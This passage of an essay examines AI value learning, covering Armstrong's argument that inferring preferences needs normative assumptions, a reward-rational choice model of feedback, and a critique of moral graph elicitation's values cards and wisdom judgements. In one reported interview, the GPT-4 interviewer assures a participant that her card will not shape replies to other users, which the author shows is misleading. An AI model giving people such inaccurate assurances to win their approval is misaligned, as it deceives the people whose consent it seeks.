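Question order may be the easiest of these problems to handle. Suppose the student ranks learning higher when the interviewer begins with his exams, and relaxation higher when she begins with his friends. She could vary the order across several conversations and average his answers. This assumes that the order is irrelevant to what he values, which is also a normative assumption, but hardly anyone would dispute it.

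Armstrong argued in *Normative assumptions* that much of what people call rationality is a theory about what shouldn't matter. He imagined three versions of an experiment in which something shifts the price that people will pay for a product. In the first, they hear a random number beforehand. In the second, the seller insults or compliments them. In the third, the seller's insult or compliment is also broadcast to the world. He would call the shift a bias in the first case and perfectly rational in the third, with the private insult somewhere in between. He did not run the new versions and was guessing how people would behave in them. The difference comes from a shared view that random numbers are irrelevant to people's values and that public humiliation is not, rather than from anything in the behaviour itself.

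Question order resembles the random number, but culture and personal history don't. If the student values learning because his grandmother never had the chance to go to school, few people would want an AI to discount her influence. If he values it because an older brother used to mock him for being stupid, people might disagree about whether the AI should discount that. A method that relies on self-description therefore needs a further assumption about which influences on an answer to discount. Armstrong conceded that different people and cultures would make such choices very differently.

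### Looking inside the person

In the poker example from Appendix C of the 2018 paper, Alice makes the same call whether she wants Bob's money or hopes to seduce him by letting him win. Someone who could read her program would know her motive, because one version calls if the cards give her a better than even chance of winning, and the other calls if Bob's manner suggests a worse than even chance.

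If Alice were human, people would usually find out whether she wanted Bob or money by watching how she played when she knew Bob's cards, seeing how she responded when he flirted, or hearing what she told her closest friends. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong replies that such evidence works only because people already interpret one another through many shared assumptions. Without those assumptions, an Alice who wants Bob could act exactly like an Alice who wants money in every situation, including when she confides in friends, though she wouldn't fit anyone's ordinary idea of a human.

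Reading the program gets around Theorem 1, because the theorem concerns agents whose policy is all that the observer knows. An interview doesn't. Suppose one student answers "learning" after remembering how he felt on the evenings when he studied, and another gives the same answer after guessing what the interviewer hopes to hear. The transcripts are identical, even though the students reasoned differently. The interviewer could ask how each of them arrived at his answer, but using the replies as evidence of their thinking requires assuming that the students are sincere and competent, which is what the interviewer was hoping to check.

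Armstrong suggested in *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* that brain imaging might one day do for people what reading the code does for Alice. A commenter on the earlier post doubted this, predicting that most neuroscientists would say their models and data were not good enough and still would not be in ten years. Even a perfect scan would show the brain's parts without labels.

### Armstrong's attempt to supply the assumptions

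Armstrong remained fairly optimistic. He described value learning as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because researchers could try to extract the assumptions that people already share instead of inventing new ones. The commenter objected that extracting people's assumptions is no easier than extracting their preferences. Armstrong agreed, but didn't think either task was insoluble.

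In 2019 he turned this into a research agenda for combining one person's preferences into a utility function. As the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) summarised it, the AI does most of the inference about preferences, but people have to build in the correct assumptions, definitions and methods.

The central assumption is that preferences are in people's mental models, where they imagine situations and label some as better than others. A partial preference is one such comparison, between situations that differ in one respect while everything else stays the same. The student has one if he pictures tomorrow evening with a book and tomorrow evening with his phone, and feels that the book would be better. Armstrong acknowledged that he was choosing to define these comparisons as the raw material of a person's values, and didn't claim that any fact forced him to. Theorem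 1 does not apply to these comparisons because they are features of a person's thinking, not of their behaviour.

Asking a question is the obvious way to get someone to form a mental model, so Armstrong also had to decide which questions to allow. He worried that a question can push people in a particular direction or create a preference where there was none, and that longer interactions increase this risk. His agenda therefore relies on "one-step hypotheticals", brief questions that disturb a person's normal state of mind as little as possible. He treats what people say as a good proxy for their partial preferences when they are likely to be telling the truth about them.

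People also have preferences about their preferences, which Armstrong calls meta-preferences. The student, for example, may wish that he cared less about his phone. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarises the procedure as sorting the partial preferences by level and combining them from the top down, until they form a utility function over whole histories of the world. Higher-level preferences adjust lower ones but don't automatically overrule them. Suppose that the student's preference for scrolling has a weight of 5 and his preference for learning has a weight of 4. A strong wish to be more studious might add 2 to learning, which would then outweigh scrolling, but a faint wish that added only 0.5 would not be enough.

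Armstrong's agenda gives much more weight to people's own view of themselves than inverse reinforcement learning does, but it differs sharply from moral graph elicitation in what it counts as contamination. Armstrong wanted a person's preferences at or around one moment, with as little influence from the questioner as possible. An extended interview in which someone works out what matters to them is close to what his restriction was meant to exclude. For Klingefjord and colleagues, working that out is the purpose of the conversation. Armstrong also did not try to improve people's values. His procedure would remove preferences that rest on factual errors, but it would still give a bigot a bigoted utility function.

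It remained a plan, and Armstrong gave it at least a 10% chance of leading to a safe AI. One commenter said that he valued positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one. He couldn't see how standard machine learning would extend his preference to such cases. Armstrong agreed that it couldn't yet, and described the difficulty as working out what the symbols in a person's head refer to.

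### A separate model for each kind of evidence

An AI that learns from both the student's evenings and his answers also has to decide how much weight to give each. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers a general way to set up this problem by treating every kind of feedback as an approximately rational choice from a set of options, even when the person doesn't think of it as a choice. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have left it on, so the robot can infer that standing still was better than whatever it was about to do.

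To interpret a piece of feedback, the AI needs to know the set of options C and a "grounding function" ψ, which translates each option into something the robot might do. The probability that a person with reward function r picks option c is then

P(c | r) = exp(k · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(k · r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C, and k measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At k = 0 they choose at random, and as k grows they almost always choose the best.

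Each kind of feedback needs its own version. When a person compares two behaviours, those behaviours are the options, and no translation is necessary. For punishment, Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people reward or punish a robot relative to their expectations, so a punishment means that the robot did worse than expected, not that it did badly. For language, the options are all the things the person might have said, and an instruction stands for every behaviour consistent with it. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could comply by never moving, but someone who wanted that would have said so. Likewise, the student who says that learning matters more than scrolling is probably not asking to study all night, every night, but the AI needs some idea of what else he could have said to know that.

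The formula has sincerity built in. Words get no reward of their own, only the reward of the behaviour that they stand for, so the student who likes to sound serious can't appear in it. Competence enters through k, and the student shows how much depends on that number. Let d be the amount by which studying is better for him than scrolling, which is negative if scrolling is better. Use k₁ for his evenings and k₂ for his answers, and suppose that an AI has seen him scroll on 100 evenings and say "learning" once. Jeon and colleagues combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, on the assumption that each is independent of the others once the reward function is given. The evidence then multiplies the odds of d against −d by

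exp((k₂ − 100k₁) · d)

His one answer outweighs his evenings only if k₂ is more than 100 times k₁. If k₁ is 0, the AI ignores the evenings and believes his answer. If the two are equal, the AI concludes with great confidence that he prefers his phone.

Letting the AI estimate k₁ and k₂ from the same record does not help. Reversing the signs of d, k₁ and k₂ together leaves every probability unchanged, just as reversing a planner and its reward function does in the 2018 paper. Forbidding negative values of k removes that ambiguity, but the AI then concludes that the student prefers scrolling. If he does and k₁ is very large, the model predicts all 100 evenings almost perfectly, and it can set k₂ to 0 and treat his answer as a coin toss. If he prefers studying, the model can do no better than treat every evening as a coin toss, which makes the record extremely unlikely. So anyone who wants the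 AI to believe the student has to assume in advance that people are more reliable when they describe their values than when they act on them. That may well be true of people and their phones, but it seems less true of people who say they value honesty.

Jeon and colleagues warn that if a robot's model of people is wrong, it may learn a worse reward function from them than a designer would have written by hand. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) also note that learning a reward function from human feedback requires a model of how people form preferences, but they studied whether people could be influenced to express their preferences in the way a chosen model assumes. An interviewer who shows people how to describe what matters to them may have a similar effect. This could make their self-descriptions more reliable,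 but the interviewer would also have influenced what they say they value.

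## How an interview becomes a values card

In moral graph elicitation, a chatbot interviews people and shows them how to describe what matters to them in an unusual form. If the student answered "learning", the chatbot would ask what he pays attention to when he chooses to learn, discard some of his answers, and draft a values card from the rest. The designers decided which kinds of answer to discard before the first interview.

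### What counts as a value

Klingefjord and colleagues took their criterion from the philosopher Charles Taylor. As they present him, Taylor holds that people use their values as a language for evaluating options, so that an option can seem noble or mundane, beautiful or drab. They derive a first definition from this: values are criteria, used in choice, that are not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might look for one that is open and one that is intimate enough for a real conversation. Both are criteria, but only intimacy reflects something the person wants to "uphold, honor, or cherish".

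The definition excludes much of what people ordinarily call values. In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project that let members of the public vote on principles for a chatbot, the statements that won support included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice." Klingefjord and colleagues object that some of these are goals or policies, and that two people who vote for the same statement may not mean the same thing by it. Single words can also be ambiguous in this way, and their paper shows three cards that could all go under "honesty". One person attends to doubts about a claim due to the limits of their methods, another to ways a listener could misread them, and a third to bodily sensations that show whether they fully endorse what they are saying.

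To get this much detail, the method borrows from research that models a choice as a series of smaller decisions, each of which keeps or drops an option according to some criterion. What people attend to while choosing should therefore show which criteria they are using. A criterion that a person attends to when choosing is called an attentional policy. The policy is constitutive if the person considers attending to that criterion part of living well. In the final definition, a value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice. A values card gives the set a title and a one-line summary.

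When the student decides what to work on, he might consider which chapters the exam covers, whether the library is open, and which topics leave him with questions he wants to keep thinking about. The first two are means to an end. The third could be constitutive, but a classmate might look for the same topics only because they are easier to remember for the exam. Both would describe the criterion in the same words, so the interviewer has to ask why they use it and trust the answer, which again assumes that people describe themselves sincerely and competently.

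The designers also assume that instrumental criteria don't count. Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't separate means from ends, and Google's route model gave weight to distance and hills as well as to scenery. The distinction makes sense in an ambitious project, because a more capable system may find better means and mainly needs to know the ends. But observation can't establish that only ends count, or which criteria are ends. Klingefjord and colleagues admit that the distinction is a bit vague and leave a proper defence of it to others.

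### From a slogan to a card

In one of the trial's three questions, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. Participants say what ChatGPT should consider when replying, and usually offer goals, rules or slogans.

GPT-4 has four strategies for learning more about a participant's value. It usually begins by asking what the participant attends to when making a choice guided by that value. If the participant gives a rule or a slogan, it can ask what good thing the rule is meant to protect. It can also ask for a story from the participant's own life. Participants who can't think of one can describe someone they admire and say what that person would attend to.

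The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the same trial, gives examples of what the interviewer might find behind a rule. A participant who says "Talk to the local religious leader" may want the girl to have wise mentors, and one who says "Her body, her choice" may think that people have to live with the decisions they make. Once GPT-4 has a list of criteria, it checks with the participant that they are constitutive, and a second prompt turns them into a card.

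This procedure assumes that slogans are not values. Klingefjord and colleagues call a statement ideological if it aims to justify one social order over another. They think such a statement may come from a value, from peer pressure or from the pleasure of a shared cause. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a later paper, argues for thick models of value, which limit what counts as a value and record how values justify one another. It credits the method with filtering out slogans to find the criteria that guide people's decisions. The Meaning Alignment Institute also expects the filter to uncover agreement. The World Values Survey asks 60,000 people whether they agree with statements such as "We depend too much on science and not enough on faith", but it doesn't ask what ways of living they think science or faith protects. The Institute suspects that those answers would differ much less.

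This may be true of many slogans, but "no one may own another person" also aims to justify one social order over another, and a nineteenth-century abolitionist might have cared about that more than anything else. An interviewer who asked what he attended to in his own choices could produce a good card about noticing the dignity of everyone he met, but the card would leave out his demand that other people stop owning slaves.

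Another assumption is that a value that suits a person will also suit a chatbot, since the follow-up questions are about the participant's life but the card is for a chatbot. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the best values for a person and for a language model may differ, for example when someone needs a therapist.

### Merging the cards

Many people describe similar values, so the method merges their cards. It keeps a pool of standard cards, which starts empty. After each interview, GPT-4 drafts a card. Before the participant sees it, a program looks for standard cards with similar lists of attentional policies, ignoring titles and summaries. A language model then decides whether any of these cards expresses the same value as the draft.

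Two cards count as the same only if they meet four conditions:

- Someone following either list would pay attention to exactly the same things.
- Each card would fully capture what the other card's author cares about.
- Both cards have about the same level of detail.
- Both authors would regard any remaining difference as an oversight and agree to correct it.

If there is a match, the participant sees the standard card and says how well it represents them. Otherwise, their own card is added to the pool.

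In the trial, about 485 people got a values card, but the final graph had only 85 cards, so roughly 400 people ended up with a card that GPT-4 had first drafted for someone else. When asked afterwards, 95% of participants said that the merged value represented them well.

The conditions are strict, but two of them concern what participants would say about each other's cards. The participants never meet, so a language model predicts whether they would agree. If it wrongly classifies a real difference as an oversight, the later participant can still object, but only if they notice what is missing from a card that probably looks quite good.

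### What the 2024 study measured

Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 participants through the online platform Prolific to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Besides the questions about abortion and homework, participants could choose one about which weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. All three were deliberately divisive. The whole process, including the later judgements about which values are wiser, took a median of 15 minutes.

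The researchers report that 97% of participants reached a values card, including some who began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". They also report that 89.1% felt well represented by the process. According to the Institute's report, participants thought the cards expressed what they cared about better than their first answers had, and 71% said the process clarified their thinking.

To find out whether the process worked less well for ideological participants, the researchers had a language model rate everyone's first message for political slogans, strong judgements about other people's lives and attempts to persuade. They found no correlation between these ratings and answers to a follow-up question about whether the values that people had submitted and voted for reflected what mattered to them. This is mildly reassuring, because a process that tried to convert people should have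 annoyed the most ideological participants. But almost everyone was satisfied, which left little variation for ideology to explain. The question also covered the values that people voted for, so the answers don't show how well people thought their own cards reflected what mattered to them.

For comparison, the researchers ran two studies on pol.is, a website where people submit short statements and vote on other people's. Each had 300 participants, again representative of the United States. One repeated the Collective Constitutional AI exercise, which asked people to help pick rules for a chatbot, starting from 25 of the original statements. The other used the abortion question, starting from 25 first replies that participants had given to the interviewer. Moral graph elicitation scored higher than pol.is on every relevant survey question.

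This is good evidence that people prefer the interview to voting on statements, but weaker evidence that the cards are accurate. After several minutes of answering questions about their own life, a person may feel better represented than someone who has been voting on strangers' remarks, regardless of what is on the card. In the abortion comparison, the pol.is participants also started with the kind of raw first answers that the interview is meant to improve on.

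Using these ratings as evidence of accuracy assumes that people approve of a card because it describes them correctly. They might also approve because it is flattering or close enough, or because they want to finish. The Institute cautions that participants had judged only the process and had never used a model trained on the graph. It expects satisfaction to fall once the graph has consequences that some people dislike.

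### The "Religious Adherence" card

The paper includes one complete interview. The language model had rated this participant's first answer about abortion the most ideological of all. She wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that life is sacred to God, and that an abortion would be murder. When the interviewer asked for a personal story, she quoted the commandment against killing. When it asked again, she said that in college she had once thought she was pregnant. She was already a Christian, and would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself.

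Asking about her own history had worked. The interviewer asked what she attends to when she looks back, and she said she had matured in her faith and was no longer pro-choice. She said she now thinks about how others would feel, and she remembered how scared she had been and that she had not fully considered the outcome of her actions. The interviewer then asked whether these things helped her towards the right path, and she replied that they would if she remembered to look to the Bible. It asked whether consulting the Bible made her feel more confident and more aligned with her values, and she said it did.

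Under the resulting card, "Religious Adherence", ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The card has four lines, each of which can be compared with what she said.

| What the card tells ChatGPT to attend to | The closest thing she had said |
| --- | --- |
| Situations where the user's religious beliefs guide their decisions | When Christians don't know what to do, the Bible tells them |
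| Feelings of loyalty and blessing when following religious principles | The Bible makes her more confident; she mentioned neither loyalty nor blessing |
| Actions that fit the user's religious beliefs | Consulting the Bible makes her more aligned in her values, a phrase the interviewer had suggested |
| Consequences of not following religious beliefs | She had not fully considered the outcome of her actions when she thought she was pregnant |

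The card leaves out her fear and her concern for how others would feel, although these were her most direct answers when asked what she attends to. It is also unclear how the interviewer established that the criteria were constitutive. It ended by asking whether consulting the Bible helped her feel confident and aligned, and someone who valued the Bible only as a means to confidence could have said yes to both.

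When she saw the card, she answered "Yes exactly", but said it should apply only if the person is a Christian. She said her Bible taught that other religions are false, so encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The interviewer assured her that the card was specific to her and would not guide interactions with all users. It also said that ChatGPT would respect the beliefs of people from other religions, which was what she objected to. She said no again, because she could not encourage anyone to follow a false god. The interviewer then asked her to consider only her own interactions with ChatGPT, and she said yes, "but only with fellow Christians". The interviewer left the card's wording unchanged and thanked her for submitting her value.

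The assurance conflicted with the project's purpose. The Institute's report describes the goal as "one fine-tuned model" for people across ideological groups and cultures, and the 2024 paper proposes training a shared model on the values that participants judge wisest. If this card won in its context, it could shape the model's replies to Muslims and Buddhists. The participant therefore approved the card based on a misleading account of its use.

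She assumed that adherence is good because her religion is true. The card is instead based on the interviewer's assumption that it is good for people to follow whatever religion they have. The only evidence about whether she shared that assumption was that she had repeatedly rejected it.

The designers could defend leaving her condition out of a public system, but that wouldn't show that it wasn't part of what she valued. Her condition concerned what other people should hear, while the designers want a person's own criteria of choice. A model that serves everyone can hardly tell Buddhists that their religion is a lie. Many people would prefer the card to her version, and I expect that includes most people who work on chatbots. But the method had a place for her condition, because the moral graph attaches values to contexts, and "when advising a Christian" could have been one.

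Klingefjord and colleagues say the interview succeeded in gathering her constitutive attentional policies and substantially reduced the ideology in her first answer. The card is less ideological, but judging by the transcript, that is partly because it leaves out something she had insisted on.

### Whether people know what they attend to

Klingefjord and colleagues give a general reason to trust the cards. They argue that people become familiar with a value's path of attention only by living by that value regularly. A rousing speech or social pressure can get someone to repeat a slogan, but can't as easily supply the details of what to attend to. They claim only that this makes values "somewhat more difficult to fabricate", and they limit the claim to well-meaning participants.

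The argument is plausible when people produce the details themselves. A nurse who has sat with dying patients can probably describe what she watches for better than someone who has only heard a talk on compassion. But GPT-4 writes the card, and recognising a good description takes less experience than producing one. The participant with the "Religious Adherence" card didn't have to think of loyalty or blessing. Asking about role models weakens the argument further, because it invites people to describe a path of attention they admire in someone else and may never have followed.

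It also matters whether people can report what guides their choices. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on everyday confabulation, describes the best-known evidence that they often can't, an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. They presented the task as a consumer survey and asked some people to choose between four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Position strongly influenced the choice, and people tended to pick the pair furthest to their right. When asked why, they gave reasons, but none of them mentioned position. An interviewer who turned those reasons into a card would have recorded criteria that could not have distinguished one pair from another.

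More recent work suggests that self-knowledge is more accurate. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or films to watch, with nine attributes for each option. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films, where 1 is a perfect match. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

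The researchers also showed each person's choices to an observer, who earned a bonus for working out the weights correctly. The observers' average correlations were lower than those for people's own reports, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So people's reports contained information about their choices that observers had not extracted from the same record, which supports asking people as well as watching them.

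But the result doesn't remove the need for normative assumptions. To estimate the weights, Morris and colleagues assumed that people choose either by a fully rational method or by some combination of three common shortcuts. If they had allowed every possible method, any weights would have fitted the choices. Their participants also had a list of attributes in front of them, knew from the start to notice how they chose, and reported on choices they had just made. Someone remembering a pregnancy scare from college has none of these advantages. Knowing that you gave a lot of weight to the kitchen also doesn't tell you whether attending to kitchens is part of living well.

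*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) reports a more troubling experiment, in which 160 people in a park rated their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. About half rated general principles, and the rest rated current issues in Swedish politics. Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip. When participants turned the page, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that they should be permitted to.

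The experimenters then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed. 69% of participants accepted at least one of the reversed answers as their own. Three independent raters, who didn't know the participants' original views, judged that 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People who rated their own moral convictions as strong were no better at noticing the reversals. Even when participants had chosen an extreme end of the scale, they missed 31% of the reversals.

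This partly supports the designers. The statements in the survey were close to what they would call slogans, and if people can swap one for its opposite without noticing, slogans are a poor guide to what they value. But the participants also gave fluent, apparently sincere reasons for positions they had not taken, and the interview relies on people's reasons. Approving a card also resembles accepting an answer on the clipboard, because in both cases people are shown a written statement that is supposed to be theirs and say whether it is. For the roughly 400 participants with merged cards, the statement came from someone else's interview, although the program had looked for a similar value, not an opposite one.

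Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, doubt that people in such experiments fail to notice the swaps. In their main experiment, 41 people chose between photographs on a screen and explained their choices, but in eight of the 30 trials the computer showed them the photograph they had rejected. The participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later revealed the trick and asked which pictures had changed, the participants identified 84% of the swaps. Their pupils also widened after swaps they didn't report. Of the ten people who never reported a swap, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing them anyway.

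Findings about photographs may not apply to moral convictions, and when Hall and colleagues asked their participants afterwards whether they had been suspicious, few said they had. If Grassi and colleagues are right, though, people know their own choices better than the earlier experiments suggested. That supports relying on self-report, but it weakens the case for treating approval as a sign of accuracy, because people may knowingly accept a wrong answer, and even defend it, to keep an experiment moving. A participant who has already objected to a card and been reassured twice might do the same.

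A simple control, which the 2024 study does not report, would be to change one line of a finished card before showing it to the participant. If nearly as many people approved of the altered cards, the 89.1% would mean little.

Other interview methods are designed more carefully to avoid suggesting answers. In the elicitation interview, which Pierre Vermersch developed in the late 1970s, the interviewer helps someone relive one particular experience and asks how it unfolded, avoiding questions about why. In *Neurophenomenology revisited*, Olivares, Vargas and colleagues (2015) explain that the questions are deliberately empty of content. An interviewer could ask "What happened next?" but not "Does it help you feel more confident?", which suggests an answer. In descriptive experience sampling, a beeper sounds at five or six random moments during a person's ordinary day. The person notes what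 was in their experience just before each beep, and an interviewer goes through the notes with them about a day later.

Olivares and colleagues describe comparing these methods' results across participants and interviewers as an open problem. The methods are also slow, while moral graph elicitation takes 15 minutes and needs no human interviewer. But a small study with beepers could test whether people who approve a card about noticing other people's feelings actually notice them when making a decision.

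## What a judgement of wisdom adds

A values card records what someone attends to when choosing, but not whether they would do better to attend to something else. In the second half of moral graph elicitation, participants therefore compare cards and judge which values are wiser. By Klingefjord and colleagues' definition, a person considers value A wiser than value B in some context if, once they have learned to choose by A, they no longer need to choose by B there. They might no longer need B because A clarifies what was really important about it, or because A adequately balances B with other important values.

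Suppose the student used to spend his evenings on whatever demanded least of him, because he wanted a rest. Then he takes a course he enjoys, notices that an hour with a good chapter leaves him fresher than an hour on his phone, and starts choosing what absorbs him. If that was the kind of rest he had wanted all along, the new value has clarified the old one, and he can stop asking which option demands least. An example of balancing is someone torn between honesty and tact who learns to look for truths that a friend can use, a criterion that takes both concerns into account.

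Under this definition, preferring a value is not enough to make it wiser. The student could prefer absorbing evenings but still need easy ones, and then absorption would not be the wiser value. The definition also applies to only one context at a time, since someone with flu would probably not find a chapter on thermodynamics restful.

### Taylor's epistemic gain

The idea of clarification comes from Charles Taylor, who calls such a step an "epistemic gain". In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, he uses the phrase for people who come to see their own culture as one among many. They may be unhappier afterwards and may lose something valuable, but they understand the human condition better.

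In the essay, Taylor argues against the view that reason cannot settle moral disagreements. He reports that when he discusses such disputes with students, someone soon asks for criteria, meaning considerations that both sides must accept and that show one side to be right. Deep disputes seldom have such criteria, but Taylor, drawing on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, argues that people can instead examine the move from one position to the other. If someone can convincingly explain the move from position X to position Y as a gain in understanding, and nobody can explain the move from Y to X that way as plausibly, then Y is better than X.

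His main example comes from physics. Followers of Aristotle held that nothing moves without a mover, and they searched in vain for whatever kept a cannonball moving after it left the cannon. Theories based on inertia explained both the cannonball's flight and why that search had failed, since steady motion needs no mover. Nobody can give a convincing account of a physicist learning something by returning from inertia to the Aristotelian view.

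Taylor thinks that people's views of themselves can improve in a similar way. In one of his examples, Joe is unsure whether he loves Anne, because he also resents her and has vaguely assumed that nobody can do both. Once he sees that the two feelings are compatible, he is sure that he loves her. In another, Pete, an eldest child, screams at his parents and is arrogant towards his younger siblings because he half-believes that the eldest is owed more. When he recognises this belief, he can't accept it, and he changes his behaviour. Both trust their new view because they reached it by clearing up a confusion.

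### Chang's more comprehensive value

The idea of balancing comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In *All Things Considered* (2004), she asks how considerations as different as cost, healthfulness and taste can produce a single verdict about lunch. She suggests that "all things considered" stands in for a more comprehensive value, which has the separate considerations as parts and determines how much each one counts. For example, a committee hiring a philosopher might prefer a more original candidate to a clearer one. On her account, the comprehensive value here is philosophical talent, which determines that the first candidate's originality outweighs the second's clarity.

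Chang holds that many comprehensive values have no name. She imagines two secretaries in 1950 comparing the ways their bosses mistreat women. They can agree that one kind of behaviour is worse than another, although they don't yet have the term "sexual harassment". Chang's *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being* suggests that when moral duties conflict with a person's own interests, the value that joins the two is also typically nameless.

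This could make it too easy to invent values, so Chang distinguishes real ones from "Frankenstein" values, which someone has stitched together. Nobody would know how to choose between a corkscrew, an equation and a plate of sea urchin sushi on the basis of usefulness, beauty and taste. Anyone who said that beauty counts ten times as much as taste would be making up a rule. With a real comprehensive value, a person can be wrong about how much weight each part has. Chang admits that she can't explain what holds the parts together, and she claims only that her view deserves to be taken seriously. Okapal criticises her arguments for it in *Problematic Arguments For Comprehensive Values*. Moral graph elicitation doesn't depend on Chang being right, because it needs only some values that balance others, whereas she proposes a general account of how such verdicts are possible.

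Taylor and Chang differ on what happens to the old value. In Taylor's example, Pete gives up his belief about eldest children altogether. In Chang's, a hiring committee that understands philosophical talent still has to look for originality, because originality is part of that talent. The phrase "no longer needs to choose by B" fits Pete well, but it fits Chang's cases only if the wiser card includes the concerns of the old one, so that someone can stop using B as a separate criterion without neglecting what B protected.

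### From two cards to an arrow

Few participants could apply this definition to a pair of cards alone, so GPT-4 writes stories for them. One prompt groups cards that could plausibly be less wise and wiser versions of each other. For each pair, the model then writes down what both values are really about, what moving from the old value to the new one clarified about the old one, and how each line of the old card looks to someone who holds the new value. It turns these notes into a short story told by someone who has made that move.

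Each participant sees three stories, chosen for their similarity to the participant's own concerns, with the cards alongside, and says whether the person in each story became wiser. Participants can answer yes, no or not sure, and a majority of yes answers creates an arrow. An earlier report by the Meaning Alignment Institute gives slightly different rules. Participants could call the move an increase in wisdom, a decrease, or an unrelated or parallel concern, or say that they were unsure. The researchers discarded an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers were too scattered.

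One story in the 2024 paper comes from the question about the boy who won't do his homework, in the context "when motivation is an issue". It moves from a card called "Inspiring Discipline" to one called "Igniting Curiosity". Under the first, ChatGPT should attend to role models, strategies for instilling discipline, and the sense of achievement that comes from disciplined actions. The second lists moments when someone's eyes light up, signs of genuine curiosity, and opportunities to guide people towards their passions. The narrator used to push himself to stick to routines and often felt exhausted. Then, after a chat with a friend about astronomy, he researched for hours without forcing himself, and he concluded that curiosity is a more enjoyable and sustainable way to grow and achieve.

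Participants agreed that moving from discipline to curiosity was a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that both values serve the same end, such as a sense of achievement, and that curiosity serves it more effectively. Participants did not rank curiosity against a third value, fostering a healthy family environment. A parent who moved from curiosity to family life would have decided that a different good mattered, which the researchers call a shift in focus.

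The distinction makes sense, but the procedure does little to preserve it. GPT-4 must first name what two values are "really about". This task presupposes that they share something, and a fluent writer can find a common concern for nearly any pair. For example, curiosity and family life could both be about a home where a child feels free to ask questions. Participants could still reject such a story as a shift in focus. The Institute's "parallel concern" option would record that reason, whereas a plain "no" would not show whether they saw a shift in focus or a loss of wisdom.

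The discipline story also fits the definition less well than it first appears to. Only the discipline card mentions achievement. In the story, curiosity is a better way to achieve things, but a value is meant to matter as more than a means. Whether curious children achieve more is also partly an empirical question, which a vote can't settle. GPT-4 wrote in its notes that curiosity can be a more powerful driver than "discipline alone", so people might need both. The narrator has only shown that he can study astronomy without discipline. The boy in the question is presumably already curious about whatever is on his computer, but he may still need discipline to do his homework.

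Someone could therefore vote yes because the narrator seems happier or curiosity sounds more attractive. The 2024 paper concedes in a footnote that the stories make it more likely, but don't guarantee, that participants mean the same thing by "wiser" as the researchers do.

### What the judgement reveals about mistakes

If people do apply the definition, their judgements supply information that an observer of behaviour lacks. Christiano's difficulty was that a system meant to improve on human decisions needs a model of human mistakes, and no record of decisions shows which ones were mistakes. A change in behaviour doesn't show this either. If an observer watches the student scroll every evening until the spring and study every evening afterwards, at least three accounts fit the change, given the same invented scores as before.

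| What happened in the spring | Study and scroll before | Study and scroll after | Which evenings were mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He learned what he had wanted all along | 1 and 0.3 | 1 and 0.3 | Those before the spring |
| His tastes changed | 0.3 and 1 | 1 and 0.3 | None |
| His parents wore him down | 0.3 and 1 | 0.3 and 1 | Those after the spring |

In the first account, his reward function stays the same while his planner improves. In the second, his planner is sound throughout and his reward function changes. In the third, his reward function stays the same and his planner gets worse, because he now gives in to pressure. These accounts all predict the same behaviour on those evenings, so by the reasoning of the 2018 paper, observing more of that behaviour could not distinguish them.

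A judgement that the student became wiser favours the first account, in which the error lay in the earlier planner, who lost 0.7 an evening by scrolling because he was looking for rest in the wrong place. A gain in wisdom corresponds to the first account, and a shift in focus to the second. Klingefjord and colleagues don't use this vocabulary, but the match is close. It gives their method a better claim to supplying what the 2018 result requires than values cards alone would have, because a card records only what someone values now, and a wisdom judgement adds information about how an AI should interpret what people did when they valued something else.

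A judgement of wisdom covers only part of the planner, though. The definition concerns criteria, and two criteria can recommend the same action. An earlier choice counts as a mistake only if the wiser value would have led to a different one. If a walk was both the easiest option and the most absorbing, the student made no mistake by walking, even if he chose it because it was easy. Neither card includes anchoring, forgetfulness or weakness of will, so the cards can't explain why a student who already valued absorption couldn't put down his phone.

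### A judgement is also an answer

A judgement of wisdom is an answer to a question, so it is part of the person's policy, like any other answer. The student's policy might now include "when asked whether the person in the story became wiser, say yes". Many pairs of planner and reward function fit this answer, as they did his earlier ones. For instance, he may have said yes only because the story was obviously meant to have a happy ending.

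The votes are more data, so the missing normative assumption is the rule for using them. In the terms of the 2018 paper, the rule could be that if most people who read a plausible story about moving from B to A in some context say that the person became wiser, then choices in that context that B favoured and A would have ruled out were mistakes. The designers supply this rule, which turns the participants' verdicts into conclusions about human error.

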